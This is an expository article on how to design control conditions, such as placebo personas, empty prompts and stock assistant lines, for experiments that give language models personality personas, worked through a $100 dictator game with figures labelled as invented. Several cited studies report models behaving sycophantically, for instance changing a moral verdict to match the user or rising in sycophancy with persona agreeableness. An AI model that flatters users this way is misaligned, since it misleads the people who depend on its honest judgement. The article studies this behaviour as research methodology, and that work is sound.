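# Placebo personas and neutral baselines as control conditions in persona experiments on language models

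## What a persona experiment compares

A persona experiment gives a language model a described character and measures how the model's answers or choices change. For example, an experimenter might tell a model that it is a warm, trusting person, ask it to split some money with a coworker, and record the amount. That amount means little by itself. The result is the difference between the mean outcomes of two conditions, so the experimenter also has to choose what the model reads in the comparison condition. Experimenters have used several options, which are not interchangeable: an empty prompt, a stock line about a helpful assistant, a character with no stated personality, and a character with an average one.

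A chat model's input begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions and is normally written by whoever built the application. The user's message follows and contains the question. A persona prompt is text, usually in the system prompt, that tells a model who it is or whom to portray. A trait persona is a persona prompt that sets a personality trait high or low. It is the treatment in these experiments, as a drug is in a clinical trial.

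### Traits and how to induce them

Most of this work takes its traits from the Big Five, the dominant scheme in personality psychology. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) describes the five as openness (curiosity versus conventionality), conscientiousness (organisation versus carelessness), extraversion (sociability versus reserve), agreeableness (cooperation versus antagonism) and neuroticism (emotional volatility versus stability).

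Researchers can induce a trait with a list of adjectives. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García and colleagues adapted 70 bipolar adjectives from the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. For example, "silent" marks low extraversion and "talkative" marks high. Qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" let them set each trait at up to nine levels. Keluskar and colleagues reused the scheme. Their low-agreeableness persona, set at level two of nine, begins "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and adds four more adjectives of the same kind.

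Other experimenters write short descriptions. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) uses "You are a highly extroverted person: energetic, sociable, talkative, and enthusiastic". The method in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) starts from a one-line prompt, expands it into keywords, and has a model turn the keywords into a short portrait of a person with those traits. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) builds its personas from numeric trait values. The format matters for the control as well as the treatment, because a control text written like a list of seven adjectives will not resemble a portrait.

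### What the experiments measure

Questionnaires are the easiest outcome to measure. The one in *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) has 120 statements, such as "I believe that I am better than others", and the model rates how accurately each describes it. But the persona and the test tend to use the same vocabulary. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) raises a validity concern about using questionnaires both to induce a trait and to measure it. A model that has just read that it is compassionate can agree that it cares about people without having taken on much of a personality.

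Personas shift a model's behaviour less readily than its questionnaire answers. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models an agreeable persona or a default prompt, then tested whether the outputs alone could predict which prompt had been used. Questionnaire scores for agreeableness predicted it clearly, with logistic regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4 per standard deviation. Sycophancy, measured by whether a model changed its verdict on a moral dilemma to match the user's, gave coefficients between −0.05 and 0.32, not all of them distinguishable from zero.

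Some experimenters adapt classic psychology studies. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) put personality-prompted models through a bargaining game and a simulated Milgram experiment, in which an authority orders the subject to give another person electric shocks. The most agreeable personas quit earlier than a personality-neutral baseline, whereas more agreeable humans tend to give stronger shocks. Other experimenters use agent tasks, where the model acts over many steps. Keluskar and colleagues had teams of agents write code and develop research ideas, and had pairs negotiate a price. Low agreeableness cut GPT-4o's research milestones from 10.5 to 3.5 but did not significantly change its coding milestones, so the measured effect of a persona can depend on the task.

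In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player. The second player has no say, so the gift reflects generosity or a sense of fairness rather than strategy.

People give away about 28% on average in the dictator game, according to a 2011 meta-study that Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) cite in *Benevolent Dictators?*. They tested eight models with ten neutral wordings of the task, repeating each wording ten times. Most models centred on an even split, and when they didn't, they mostly gave more than half (Qwen was the exception). A model without a persona is therefore a poor stand-in for an average human player. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) had reported the same problem in games with a choice between two fixed allocations. Models without personas chose quite differently from the human participants,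 while models with personas consistently chose in line with them.

### Controls and placebos

A control condition should match the treatment in everything except the thing under study, so that any difference in outcomes can be attributed to that thing. Persona experiments borrow the term "placebo", Latin for "I shall please", from medicine. *The physiology of survival* traces the word from a psalm in the medieval funeral rites to singers who attended funerals to flatter the living and get a free meal, and then to treatments that doctors gave more to please patients than to help them. A medical dictionary of 1785 defined it as a commonplace method or medicine; bread pills and coloured water were typical. *Placebo and the law of identification* dates the first dictionary definition with the word "inactive" to 1933, and finds a mention of controlled studies in a 1951 definition.

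In a modern trial, the placebo is the treatment without its active ingredient. The patient still swallows a pill, talks to a doctor and expects to get better, all of which can change how the patient feels. Comparing the drug with the placebo removes these nonspecific effects from the estimate of the drug's own effect. Some trials add a third group that receives nothing, and the difference between that group and the placebo group estimates the nonspecific effects.

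Porter and Velez define nonspecific effects in survey experiments as the effects of an experiment's ancillary features. This definition also suits language models because it doesn't depend on a patient hoping to get better. They also found that published survey experiments use placebos inconsistently, and they recommend averaging over many placebos when researchers don't know which nonspecific effects are present.

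A placebo persona is the counterpart of the sugar pill. It is a persona prompt that matches the trait persona in length and form, but its content has no bearing on the trait or the measured behaviour. It lets an experimenter separate the persona-presence effect, which is the change that comes from having any persona at all, from the trait effect, which is the change that comes from the trait content with the presence of a persona held fixed.

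One weakness of the placebo analogy is that a pharmacist can usually say in advance that a sugar pill lacks the drug's active ingredient, whereas any sentence in a prompt might change the model's answer. A control text counts as inert only if it changes the measured outcome by no more than a margin the experimenter fixed in advance, and this result applies only to the text, model and task tested.

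### What a trait persona brings with it

Replacing an empty system prompt with a trait persona can change at least five things besides the trait content: the prompt's length, its emotional tone, whether it tells the model to role-play, whether it gives the model a human identity, and whether it uses words that name the measured behaviour.

Persona and control prompts can differ in length. Einwiller and colleagues found that short lines such as "You are an assistant." changed the split of the money only slightly in most models, while the much longer system prompt from DeepSeek's own product pushed several models towards giving more. That prompt was not written to portray a generous person, but its content also differs from the short lines, so the result is not clean evidence about length. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports systematically longer responses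 with a persona than without one. When its analysis kept only response pairs of similar length, some of the persona's effects shrank and others changed comparatively little. The paper treats response length as a mediator (a step on the way from the persona to the outcome) rather than a confound, because it is a consequence of the persona.

Personas also carry instructions. Han and colleagues tried three published formats for the same trait words. One begins "You are a character who is", another asks the model to respond in a way that matches a description, and the third tells it to adopt an identity and answer in strict accordance with it. Their default prompts were an empty string, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". None of these asks the model to play a part, so any contrast between the two sets combines the effect of a trait, such as being agreeable, with the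 effect of role-playing. Most personas also turn an assistant into a human, who would presumably care about money. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* isolated something close to this change by giving its questionnaire with and without the line "Answer as if you were a person."

Tone is the best documented of the things a persona prompt can change besides the intended trait. Keluskar and colleagues suspected that adjectives like "unkind" and "harsh" had effects beyond lowering agreeableness, so they wrote a milder version of the persona that was direct, candid, independent-minded and sceptical of consensus. GPT-4o reached a deal in 37% of bargaining runs at baseline, 1% with the harsh adjectives and 16% with the milder wording. This suggests that hostile language accounts for a good part of the drop, but that low agreeableness also has a real effect. The two effects can't be separated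 exactly, though, because a candid sceptic is also a somewhat different character from a selfish, distrustful one.

In a game about keeping or giving money, calling a model "selfish" is close to instructing it to keep the money, and if it does, the result mainly shows that it can follow instructions. Experimenters have a good reason to move towards wording that resembles an instruction, because concrete wording works better. Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, prefer a sentence about reacting aggressively when someone misbehaves to one that only calls the character quarrelsome. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) found that the story around a task explained 5 to 31 times as much variance in behaviour as the persona did, and concluded that personas need grounding in concrete actions for their effects to carry over to other tasks. But the closer those actions are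 to the behaviour being measured, the less the experiment can reveal about the trait.

### A worked example: agreeableness and $100

An experiment might test whether high agreeableness makes a model give more in a $100 dictator game. Yeh and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which they blended a model's next-word probabilities under a high-trait and a low-trait description and varied the balance between the two. Gifts to a coworker rose with agreeableness (a correlation of 0.49) and correlated more strongly with honesty-humility (0.74), a trait from a six-factor personality model related to the Big Five. Human studies show the same ordering. The game had no neutral condition, so the correlation alone can't show whether agreeable characters gave more than usual or disagreeable ones gave less.

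In the version here, only the system prompt varies between conditions. The user's message is: "You have $100 to divide with a coworker whose name you do not know. Decide how many dollars, from 0 to 100, the coworker receives. You keep the rest. Reply with a number only."

| Condition | System prompt | Words |
|---|---|---|
| No-prompt baseline | (empty) | 0 |
| Assistant baseline | You are a helpful assistant. | 5 |
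| Generic-person baseline | You are a person. Stay in character when you answer. | 10 |
| Placebo persona | You are a brown-haired, left-handed person. You drink tea in the morning, you read paper books, and you like the beach much better than the lake. Stay in character when you answer. | 32 |
| Trait-neutral persona | You are a moderately agreeable person. You are about as warm, patient, trusting and forgiving towards other people as the average person, no more, no less. Stay in character when you answer. | 32 |
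| High-agreeableness persona | You are a very agreeable person. You are warm and patient with people, you trust them easily, and you forgive them quickly when they annoy you. Stay in character when you answer. | 32 |

The generic person has a human identity and a role-play instruction but no traits. The placebo persona adds length and personal detail. Its beach and lake come from a list of control statements that Yeh and colleagues used in their questionnaire experiment. The trait-neutral persona is a different kind of control because it mentions agreeableness and puts the character at the midpoint. The model has therefore read about the trait before it gets the question about money, which isn't the case when the persona describes tea and paper books.

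The high-agreeableness persona avoids the words "generous", "unselfish", "fair" and "sharing". This is behaviour-neutral wording, which describes a high or low trait without naming or paraphrasing the behaviour being measured. The persona still has a pleasant tone, because warmth and forgiveness sound nice in almost any phrasing. Being left-handed is neither nice nor nasty, so the contrast between the agreeable persona and the left-handed placebo includes some effect of tone as well as the effect of the trait.

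## Choosing the contrast that answers the question

An experimenter could compare the agreeable persona from the $100 game with any other prompt in the table, and each comparison answers a different question. A company that plans to put the persona into a product needs to know how gifts will change from what its users get today, so it should compare the persona with its current prompt. A researcher who studies personality wants to know whether agreeableness makes the model more generous, apart from any effect of simply having a persona, and should use a placebo for comparison. The two comparisons can give effects of different sizes, or even opposite signs, for the same model, and both can be correct.

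### Splitting a difference into parts

Let Y(c) be the mean outcome in condition c, which in this game is the average gift in dollars. The gap between the high-agreeableness persona and an empty prompt is then the sum of three contrasts:

Y(high) − Y(no prompt) = [Y(assistant) − Y(no prompt)] + [Y(placebo) − Y(assistant)] + [Y(high) − Y(placebo)]

This holds for any values because Y(assistant) and Y(placebo) cancel out. The first bracket is the assistant-line effect, the change the stock sentence makes on its own. The second is the persona-presence effect, measured relative to the assistant condition, and the third is the trait effect.

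Suppose the average gifts were $42 with no prompt, $43 with the assistant line, $35 with the placebo persona, $48 with high agreeableness and $15 with low agreeableness. (These gifts are invented, as are all the others in this section.)

| Part of the difference | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant − no prompt | +1 | +1 |
| Placebo − assistant | −8 | −8 |
| Trait persona − placebo | +13 | −20 |
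| Total: trait persona − no prompt | +6 | −27 |

Compared with the placebo persona, high agreeableness adds $13 and low agreeableness subtracts $20. Compared with the empty prompt, high agreeableness adds only $6 and low agreeableness subtracts $27, because the placebo persona itself subtracts $7. An experimenter who ran only the empty prompt and the two trait personas would see the much more lopsided result and might conclude that the model is already about as agreeable as it can get.

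If the trait effect at the high pole had been $5 instead of $13, the agreeable persona would have given $40, which is less than the model gives with no prompt. An experimenter without a placebo would then have reported that agreeableness makes the model stingier. The effect of having a persona and the effect of the trait do have opposite signs in some real experiments. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) found that sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B rose with a persona's agreeableness (a correlation of 0.87), although the average persona scored 0.05 for sycophancy and the generic assistant 0.36.

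*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) comes close to isolating the third bracket. It simulates people who ask a chatbot for help, and its placebo personas lack the psychological profile but keep the same country, age, occupation and other biographical details. However, removing the profile also shortens the prompt from 6,243 to 1,723 characters and removes the instruction to enact the profile, so the contrast mixes the effect of the traits with the effects of prompt length and role-playing.

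*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the user's message. It compares a message that expresses a cognitive bias with a neutral message, so that a change of format alone can't explain the difference. Since the two kinds of message may also differ in sentiment, assertiveness and word count, the paper matches them statistically on such features. A persona experimenter can do the same, but matching the texts while writing them is easier.

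Even with a good placebo, an experiment compares two particular texts. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that any edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because it changes both the variable of interest and the wording. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% of the time when they reworded a sentence without changing its meaning. They also reanalysed an earlier study of how patient demographics and writing style affect models, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant against the rewording baseline. The method still detected gender bias in a task where models guess occupations from biographies.

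A flip rate counts changes in either direction, while random increases and decreases partly cancel in a difference in mean gifts. Persona contrasts are therefore less exposed to this problem than flip rates. But a single placebo can still raise or lower the mean gift by accident, and the $13 would then include that effect.

### High minus low

A simpler design drops the baseline and compares the two poles directly. In the example, the agreeable character gives $33 more than the disagreeable one. Anything that adds the same amount to both gifts cancels out, including the effects of length, a human identity, the role-play instruction and having a persona at all, so researchers don't have to write a placebo or argue about whether it is inert. Differences in tone don't cancel out, though, and a pleasant persona and a nasty one probably differ more in tone than either does from a placebo such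 as a left-handed tea drinker.

The $33 would be the same if low agreeableness accounted for all of it and high agreeableness had no effect, or the reverse. It also doesn't show where the model's default lies. Keluskar and colleagues found large effects from low agreeableness and little from high agreeableness. They attribute the asymmetry to developers training chat models to be cooperative and seek consensus, so that prompting for high agreeableness changes their behavior little. *PERSONA* (2026), which changes traits by adding vectors to a model's internal activations, reports a similar limit for dependability, where the unmodified model already scored 93.5.

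Saturation is a plausible explanation, but a negative persona-presence effect would produce the same lopsided pattern, as it did in the invented example. An experimenter needs a placebo to distinguish the two. The default also may not sit in the middle of the scale. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) lists its neutral baseline as medium on all five traits, but its prompt is "You are a helpful AI assistant." If that assistant is highly agreeable, the label is wrong, and the low pole will look stronger than the high pole partly because it is further from the baseline.

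High minus low also relies on an assumption, because the effect of having a persona cancels only if it shifts the gift by the same amount whichever trait the persona has. This could easily be false. The line "Stay in character when you answer" might make a model more willing to be selfish as a disagreeable character without making it more generous as an agreeable one. If the line lowers the disagreeable character's gift by a further $10 and leaves the agreeable character's gift unchanged, then $10 of the gap comes from the interaction between role-playing and the trait.

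An experimenter can test for such an interaction by giving the trait sentences to the assistant without the human character. Suppose that an agreeable assistant gives $46, $3 more than the plain assistant. The trait then adds $3 without the human character and $13 with it, and the $10 difference is the interaction. Because the trait has no single effect in this case, the experimenter should report both figures.

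Limits on the outcome scale can also prevent the persona-presence effect from canceling out of the high-minus-low contrast. Suppose the model never gives away more than $50, half the money. If having a persona had no effect by itself, the agreeable character would give 43 + 13 = $56, which the limit would reduce to $50. The disagreeable character would give 43 − 20 = $23, so the gap would be $27. With a persona-presence effect of −$8, the two characters give $48 and $15, both below the limit, and the gap is $33. The persona-presence effect has changed the result by $6. If every condition is at the limit, no contrast can detect an effect. For example, the smallest model that Shah and colleagues tested was fully sycophantic with or without a persona.

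The two poles also need separate estimates when they are compared with a control, because opposite effects can cancel out when pooled. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) gave simulated financial agents a persona's mandate once at the start, then repeated either the mandate or regulatory boilerplate of the same length at every step. The boilerplate changed behaviour little. The repeated mandate changed it a lot, but in opposite directions for different personas, so the pooled comparison between mandate and boilerplate showed no significant difference (p = 0.72).

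### What else the reader infers

Even a well-matched placebo may not isolate the trait, because the model may infer other differences between the two characters. If one is described as warm and forgiving, the model might also infer that this character is older, more religious or better off than the left-handed tea drinker in the placebo, and a richer character might well give more money away.

Survey researchers have the same problem with human readers. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey formalise it in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018). Information equivalence holds if two versions of a text change beliefs about the attribute of interest but leave every respondent with the same beliefs about the background of the scenario. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because respondents form these beliefs after they read the text. If information equivalence fails, the measured effect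 may not even have the same sign as the effect of the attribute.

Dafoe and colleagues tested this on 3,080 Americans. Respondents read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, described as either a democracy or not a democracy, and said whether they would support using force against it. They also answered questions about ten background features, including the country's region, wealth and main religion. Most of these questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that respondents would be less likely to think of the answers as consequences of democracy.

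With the basic text, the two groups differed on all ten features. Respondents thought the "democracy" was richer, more likely to be white and Christian, and more likely to be an American ally. These inferences are reasonable given how real democracies differ from other countries. Dafoe and colleagues therefore suggest predicting such inferences by asking what tends to go with the attribute outside the experiment.

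They also compared some remedies. Asking respondents to treat the scenario as abstract didn't help. Stating facts about trade and alliances reduced the differences on those facts and closely related ones, but not on the rest. The best remedy was a story in which an assassin shoots a democratic president, who either survives, or dies and is replaced by a military dictatorship. The form of government then depends on luck, so it carries little information about the country. Respondents were less willing to attack a democracy in every version, so a failure of information equivalence doesn't always make the answer badly wrong.

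A story in which chance assigns a personality trait would be difficult to write. Dafoe and colleagues couldn't easily imagine a random process that assigns race, and one that assigns agreeableness seems about as hard to imagine, because few believable accidents would make two otherwise identical people differ in warmth.

### Simulated people change with the treatment

Human respondents have a fixed age, income and history before the experiment begins. A model fills in these details for a simulated person as the task requires them, after it has read the treatment. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) showed the consequences by having GPT-4o mini play a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products, at eleven prices from zero to twice the regular price.

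When the price rose, the model also filled in higher prices for the customer's previous purchase and the competing product, and more days until the product expired. These would be sensible guesses in a real shop, but a randomly chosen price carries no such information. As the price went up, simulated demand rose and then fell, while demand among about 1,000 human respondents only fell.

Gui and Toubia found that stating the missing facts in the prompt helps only up to a point. Demographic details improved the demand curve but didn't fully correct it. When they also stated the competing product's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor, which real shoppers don't do. In another test, as they expanded each customer's description from 14 variables to 30, the prediction error fell and then rose. They suspect that the model gives too much weight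 to anything the prompt mentions. Similarly, in the dictator game, stating the same income for both characters would stop the model from guessing, but it would also draw attention to wealth just before a question about money.

Gui and Toubia's preferred solution is to tell the model about the experiment. They argue that the ordinary prompt is ambiguous because its price could be one set at random or one the customer happened to find. When the prompt stated that the price was random and gave its range, errors fell in every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, so some of the gain may come from the role. This is a serious drawback for persona experiments, since a model that predicts what an agreeable person would give is no longer playing that person.

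Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call the underlying process user drift, in which two simulated users start with the same persona but become different people because they receive different treatments. For example, a simulated 30-year-old man might become a serious athlete when a health coach talks to him in technical terms and a less active person when the coach speaks generally. A difference in how much the two like the coach would then partly reflect the differences between them as people.

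They split the observed difference to show the bias. Let μ(a, b) be the mean outcome under treatment a, for the population of users that the model infers under treatment b. The experiment only observes μ(1, 1) and μ(0, 0). The bias is the average of two differences, each of which holds the treatment fixed and changes only the population:

Bias = ½ [μ(1, 1) − μ(1, 0)] + ½ [μ(0, 1) − μ(0, 0)]

True effect = [μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 0)] − bias

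In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the persona stays fixed and something else is the treatment. In a trait experiment, the persona text is the treatment, but the same algebra applies. Suppose the mean gift is $48 under the agreeable persona (treatment 1) and $35 under the placebo (treatment 0), and the model imagines the agreeable character as richer. An agreeable character with the placebo character's finances would give $44, and the placebo character with the agreeable character's finances would give $39. The difference in finances changes each character's gift by $4, so the bias is $4 and agreeableness accounts for only $9 of the $13 difference between the two means.

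Nobody can observe the $44 or the $39, so Lin and colleagues look for drift with negative control outcomes, answers that the treatment shouldn't affect, such as a user's race. They compare the answers under the two treatments by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the share of each answer. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, although sampling noise keeps it above 0 in practice.

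The treatment was a leading statement about border security in one experiment and a recommendation agent that praised or criticized a book or film in the others. Most models showed substantial drift. Adding details directly related to the treatment and the outcome often reduced it, but generic details such as region, income and education at first increased it in several models. Some control questions were less than ideal. For example, a leading statement about border security could change a real person's view on the priority of fighting terrorism, so a difference there isn't clear evidence of drift.

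An experimenter can check whether the agreeable character and the placebo character differ in more than agreeableness by asking each, in separate runs, how old they are, where they were born and how many siblings they have. Agreeableness can't change any of these, so different answers would be a warning. Income is a worse choice, because agreeableness might affect what a person earns. If the answers differ, the experimenter can write the same definite facts into both prompts and rerun the game. Definite facts seem to be necessary, since *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that stating that a character has no preference often fails to hold that preference fixed.

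### When the shipped default is the right comparison

For someone who deploys a model, the right contrast is Y(high) − Y(shipped). Users will get either the agreeable persona or the product's current prompt, never a left-handed tea drinker, so only the difference between those two affects them. The shipped condition should use the product's real system prompt, because it can produce different behavior from a stock assistant line, as DeepSeek's product prompt did in the dictator game.

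Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2015), in *Confounding in Survey Experiments*, explain why the deployer can ignore most of the problems above. They distinguish the effect of a feature of the world from the effect of presenting that feature. When the experimenter wants to measure the second, whatever the reader infers from the presentation is part of the effect. If the model treats the agreeable character as rich and gives more for that reason, the extra money still reaches the users' coworkers, so it counts toward the effect the deployer wants to measure.

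A company whose product has no system prompt would see gifts rise by $6 with the persona and could reasonably ship it, but it would be wrong to treat the $6 as the effect of agreeableness. If it later replaced that persona with a tea-drinking mascot of no particular warmth, gifts would fall to $35, which the $6 difference would not have predicted. A deployer who is still choosing between personas would therefore also find the placebo useful.

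The table gives the main contrasts, with the result from the invented example where there is one.

| Question | Conditions needed | Contrast | What it leaves confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes if this persona replaces the current prompt? | Shipped prompt, high | Y(high) − Y(shipped): +6 if nothing is shipped | The trait with everything else in the persona text |
| Does the stock assistant line matter? | No prompt, assistant | Y(assistant) − Y(no prompt): +1 | Having any system prompt with what the line says |
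| Does having any persona matter? | Assistant, placebo | Y(placebo) − Y(assistant): −8 | Human identity, role-play instruction, length and the placebo's own details |
| Does raising the trait matter? | Placebo, high | Y(high) − Y(placebo): +13 | The trait with pleasant tone, choice of words and inferred background |
| Does lowering the trait matter? | Placebo, low | Y(low) − Y(placebo): −20 | The trait with hostile tone, choice of words and inferred background |
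| How far apart are the two poles? | High, low | Y(high) − Y(low): +33 | The work of one pole with that of the other; differences in tone and background; interactions and scale limits |
| Does this character differ from an average one? | Trait-neutral, high | Y(high) − Y(trait-neutral) | The trait with whatever the model takes "average" to mean |
| Does the trait effect depend on playing a person? | Assistant, agreeable assistant, placebo, high | [Y(high) − Y(placebo)] − [Y(agreeable assistant) − Y(assistant)]: +10 | Human identity with role-playing; scale limits |

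## Using no prompt, an assistant prompt or a generic person as the baseline

Three of the control conditions in the $100 game take almost no effort to write: an empty prompt, the line "You are a helpful assistant", and a generic person who is human and stays in character but has no stated traits. Each has a little more in common with the agreeable persona than the one before.

| Baseline | What it shares with the agreeable persona | What differs besides agreeableness |
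|---|---|---|
| No prompt | The user's message | Having a system prompt, human identity, role-play instruction, length, personal detail, tone |
| Assistant | The user's message, and a system prompt that assigns a role | Human identity, role-play instruction, length, personal detail, tone |
| Generic person | All of that, plus a human identity and the instruction to stay in character | Length, personal detail, tone |

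None of the three matches the persona's length, which is one reason to write a placebo.

### A model without a prompt has a character

Developers train chat models to behave like assistants, and the resulting assistant has its own personality, often a very pleasant one. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave open models of very different sizes a Big Five questionnaire and a second one on the dark traits of manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. When the models played an assistant, the larger ones scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism and the three dark traits. Some of these scores were more extreme than typical human scores.

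When the default scores near one end of a scale, personas that push toward that end seem to have little effect. If the default scores 4.7 for agreeableness on a scale from 1 to 5, a high-agreeableness persona can add at most 0.3, while a low-agreeableness persona can subtract up to 3.7. This also distorts comparisons between models, since a large model may look harder to make agreeable than a small one only because its default score is higher.

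The default also varies a lot from model to model. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025) tests whether assistants support users' control over their own lives, for example by asking what the user wants or by not taking over an important decision. With no system prompt, the nine most recent models tested scored between 30.9% and 72.9%. Defaults can change between versions of the same product too. When a user proposed a close personal or professional relationship, the Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% for keeping their distance, while the Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%.

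Persona effects measured against a no-prompt baseline are hard to compare over time, because the baseline can change between model versions. If the agreeable persona gives $48 in two successive versions of a model, but the gift without a prompt rises from $42 to $46, the measured effect falls from $6 to $2 even though the persona gives the same amount. (These gifts are invented, like the others in this section.) A paper that uses a no-prompt baseline should report the mean in each condition as well as the difference, and name the exact model version.

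### Prompts the experimenter didn't write

A model may still receive a system prompt when the experimenter doesn't supply one. Open models come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the messages into the single string of text the model reads, and some templates add a system prompt if none is given. Alibaba's template for its Qwen2.5 chat models inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." OpenAI's template for its open-weight gpt-oss models inserts a line identifying the model as ChatGPT. Meta's template for Llama 3.1 adds a knowledge cutoff and a date, which presumably matter less for a personality experiment.

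Qwen2.5's chat template inserts a default line about Qwen as an assistant only if the system message is missing. Omitting the message therefore produces an assistant baseline, and comparing it with an assistant prompt only compares two assistant prompts. An experimenter who passes an empty string instead gets an empty system message, so two papers could both report "no system prompt" and have run different conditions.

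Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, omitted the system message in their no-prompt condition. Their 13 models include Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, whose standard templates insert an assistant line, so the baseline for those two may not have been empty.

With an open model, the experimenter can easily have the software print the complete input as text, read it, and save it with the results. Hosted models are harder to check because the company may add instructions that outsiders can't see. The clearest examples of added instructions are in consumer chat products. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps and notes that they don't apply to its developer interface, so the same model can have different defaults in the two places. An experimenter using a hosted model can claim only that they supplied no system prompt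 themselves.

### Whether the assistant line changes anything

A stock assistant prompt seems to matter little for most current models. Sturgeon and colleagues compared no system prompt with "You are a helpful, accurate, and respectful assistant" in nine models from 2026, using 600 of their tests, 100 for each of six behaviours. The average scores differed by at most 3.9 percentage points, and the prompt raised the score in five models and lowered it in four. By comparison, models scored 6.5 to 21.1 points higher with a prompt about supporting the user's autonomy than with one about following requests directly and efficiently.

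This is reassuring for an outcome like theirs, which averages six behaviours, but less so for a single behaviour, because the average can hide a rise in one and a fall in another. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a known exception. It asked clarifying questions far more often than other models of its time, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the query, including a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't see this sensitivity in other models, and they leave open the question of when it occurs.

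The line is also a weak instruction. In the $100 game, the word "helpful" might make a model more generous to the coworker. Gupta and Tanwisuth show that system prompts without a persona can shift behaviour. They wrote 72 system prompts for eight priorities, such as refusing unsafe requests or answering directly, and measured how readily models refused. All 13 models refused more readily with the refusal prompts than with the answering prompts. One of the answering prompts, "Be directly helpful and answer the user's request when possible", goes only slightly further than the stock line. An assistant baseline may therefore not be neutral for an outcome such as refusal.

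Gupta and Tanwisuth varied how explicit each of the 72 prompts was. They left the no-prompt condition out of the analysis because an absent prompt has no degree of explicitness, so their statistical tests can't show how far any prompt moves a model from its unprompted behaviour. Trait experiments that cross several traits with several levels have the same problem, because the baseline has neither a trait nor a level. The experimenter can leave the baseline out of the main statistical model and still report the plain difference between each persona and the baseline.

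### Thirty helpful assistants

A baseline that uses a single assistant prompt doesn't show how much the result depends on the prompt's wording. To address this, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, used "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases written by GPT-4 as control personas, assuming that any differences among the 30 come from wording. They compared these with no persona and with 162 short personas, such as "a dentist" or "a gay person", in seven models.

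Scores for the control personas mostly clustered around the no-persona result, while scores for the other personas varied much more. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by 38.56 percentage points between its best persona (an asexual person) and its worst (a person with fascist ideology). The gap between the best and worst personas, averaged over three datasets, was 20.77 points in GPT-3.5 and 4.58 in GPT-4. These models are old, so the sizes of the effects are mainly of historical interest.

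Comparing spreads is still useful because significance tests alone are too easy to pass. When Luz de Araujo and Roth gave the models attitude questionnaires, the 162 personas differed significantly in 44 of 49 combinations of model and attitude, but the 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" did too in 35 of the 49. A significant difference therefore showed little more than that the prompt's wording had changed.

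They counted a category of personas, such as religions or professions, as receiving unequal treatment only if its refusal rates had a larger standard deviation than those of the control personas. Four of the twelve categories exceeded this threshold in GPT-4, and all twelve did in one of the Mistral models.

An experimenter can do the same in the $100 game by placing a persona on the scale of the control lines:

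distance = [Y(high) − mean of the assistant lines] ÷ standard deviation of the assistant lines

Suppose the assistant lines average $43 and the agreeable persona gives $48. If the standard deviation across the lines is $2, the persona is 2.5 standard deviations above their average, a gap that rewording alone would rarely produce. If the standard deviation is $6, the gap is less than one standard deviation, and several assistant lines probably produced amounts that large.

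Standard deviations are better for this purpose than the gap between the highest and lowest result, because the gap grows with the number of prompts. If the results for 162 personas and 30 control lines came from the same bell curve, the gap for the personas would still be about 30% wider on average.

The spread among paraphrases measures how much the wording matters, but not a shift that all of them share. In GPT-3.5, the control personas as a group rated tweets as more racist than the model did with no persona. Adding more assistant lines wouldn't have revealed this, so it is still worth running the empty prompt. And since all 30 lines describe an assistant, they can't show what happens when the model is given a human persona.

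Personas can also change how much a model's answers vary. Tosato and colleagues asked the same questions in 250 random orders with output randomness set to zero. Even the largest models, with more than 400 billion parameters, had standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales. In the abstract, they report significantly more variation for misaligned personas than for the helpful assistant, but in the results section they report a significant increase only for the schizophrenia persona. Answers varied less with a Buddhist monk persona than with the assistant.

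When gifts vary more under one condition than the other, the more variable condition needs more runs. Suppose individual gifts have a standard deviation of $4 for the assistant and $12 for the persona. With 100 independent runs of each, the standard error of the difference in mean gifts is √(4²/100 + 12²/100), or about $1.26. Moving 50 runs from the assistant to the persona reduces it to about $1.13 with the same total number of runs.

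### What experiments without a persona control can claim

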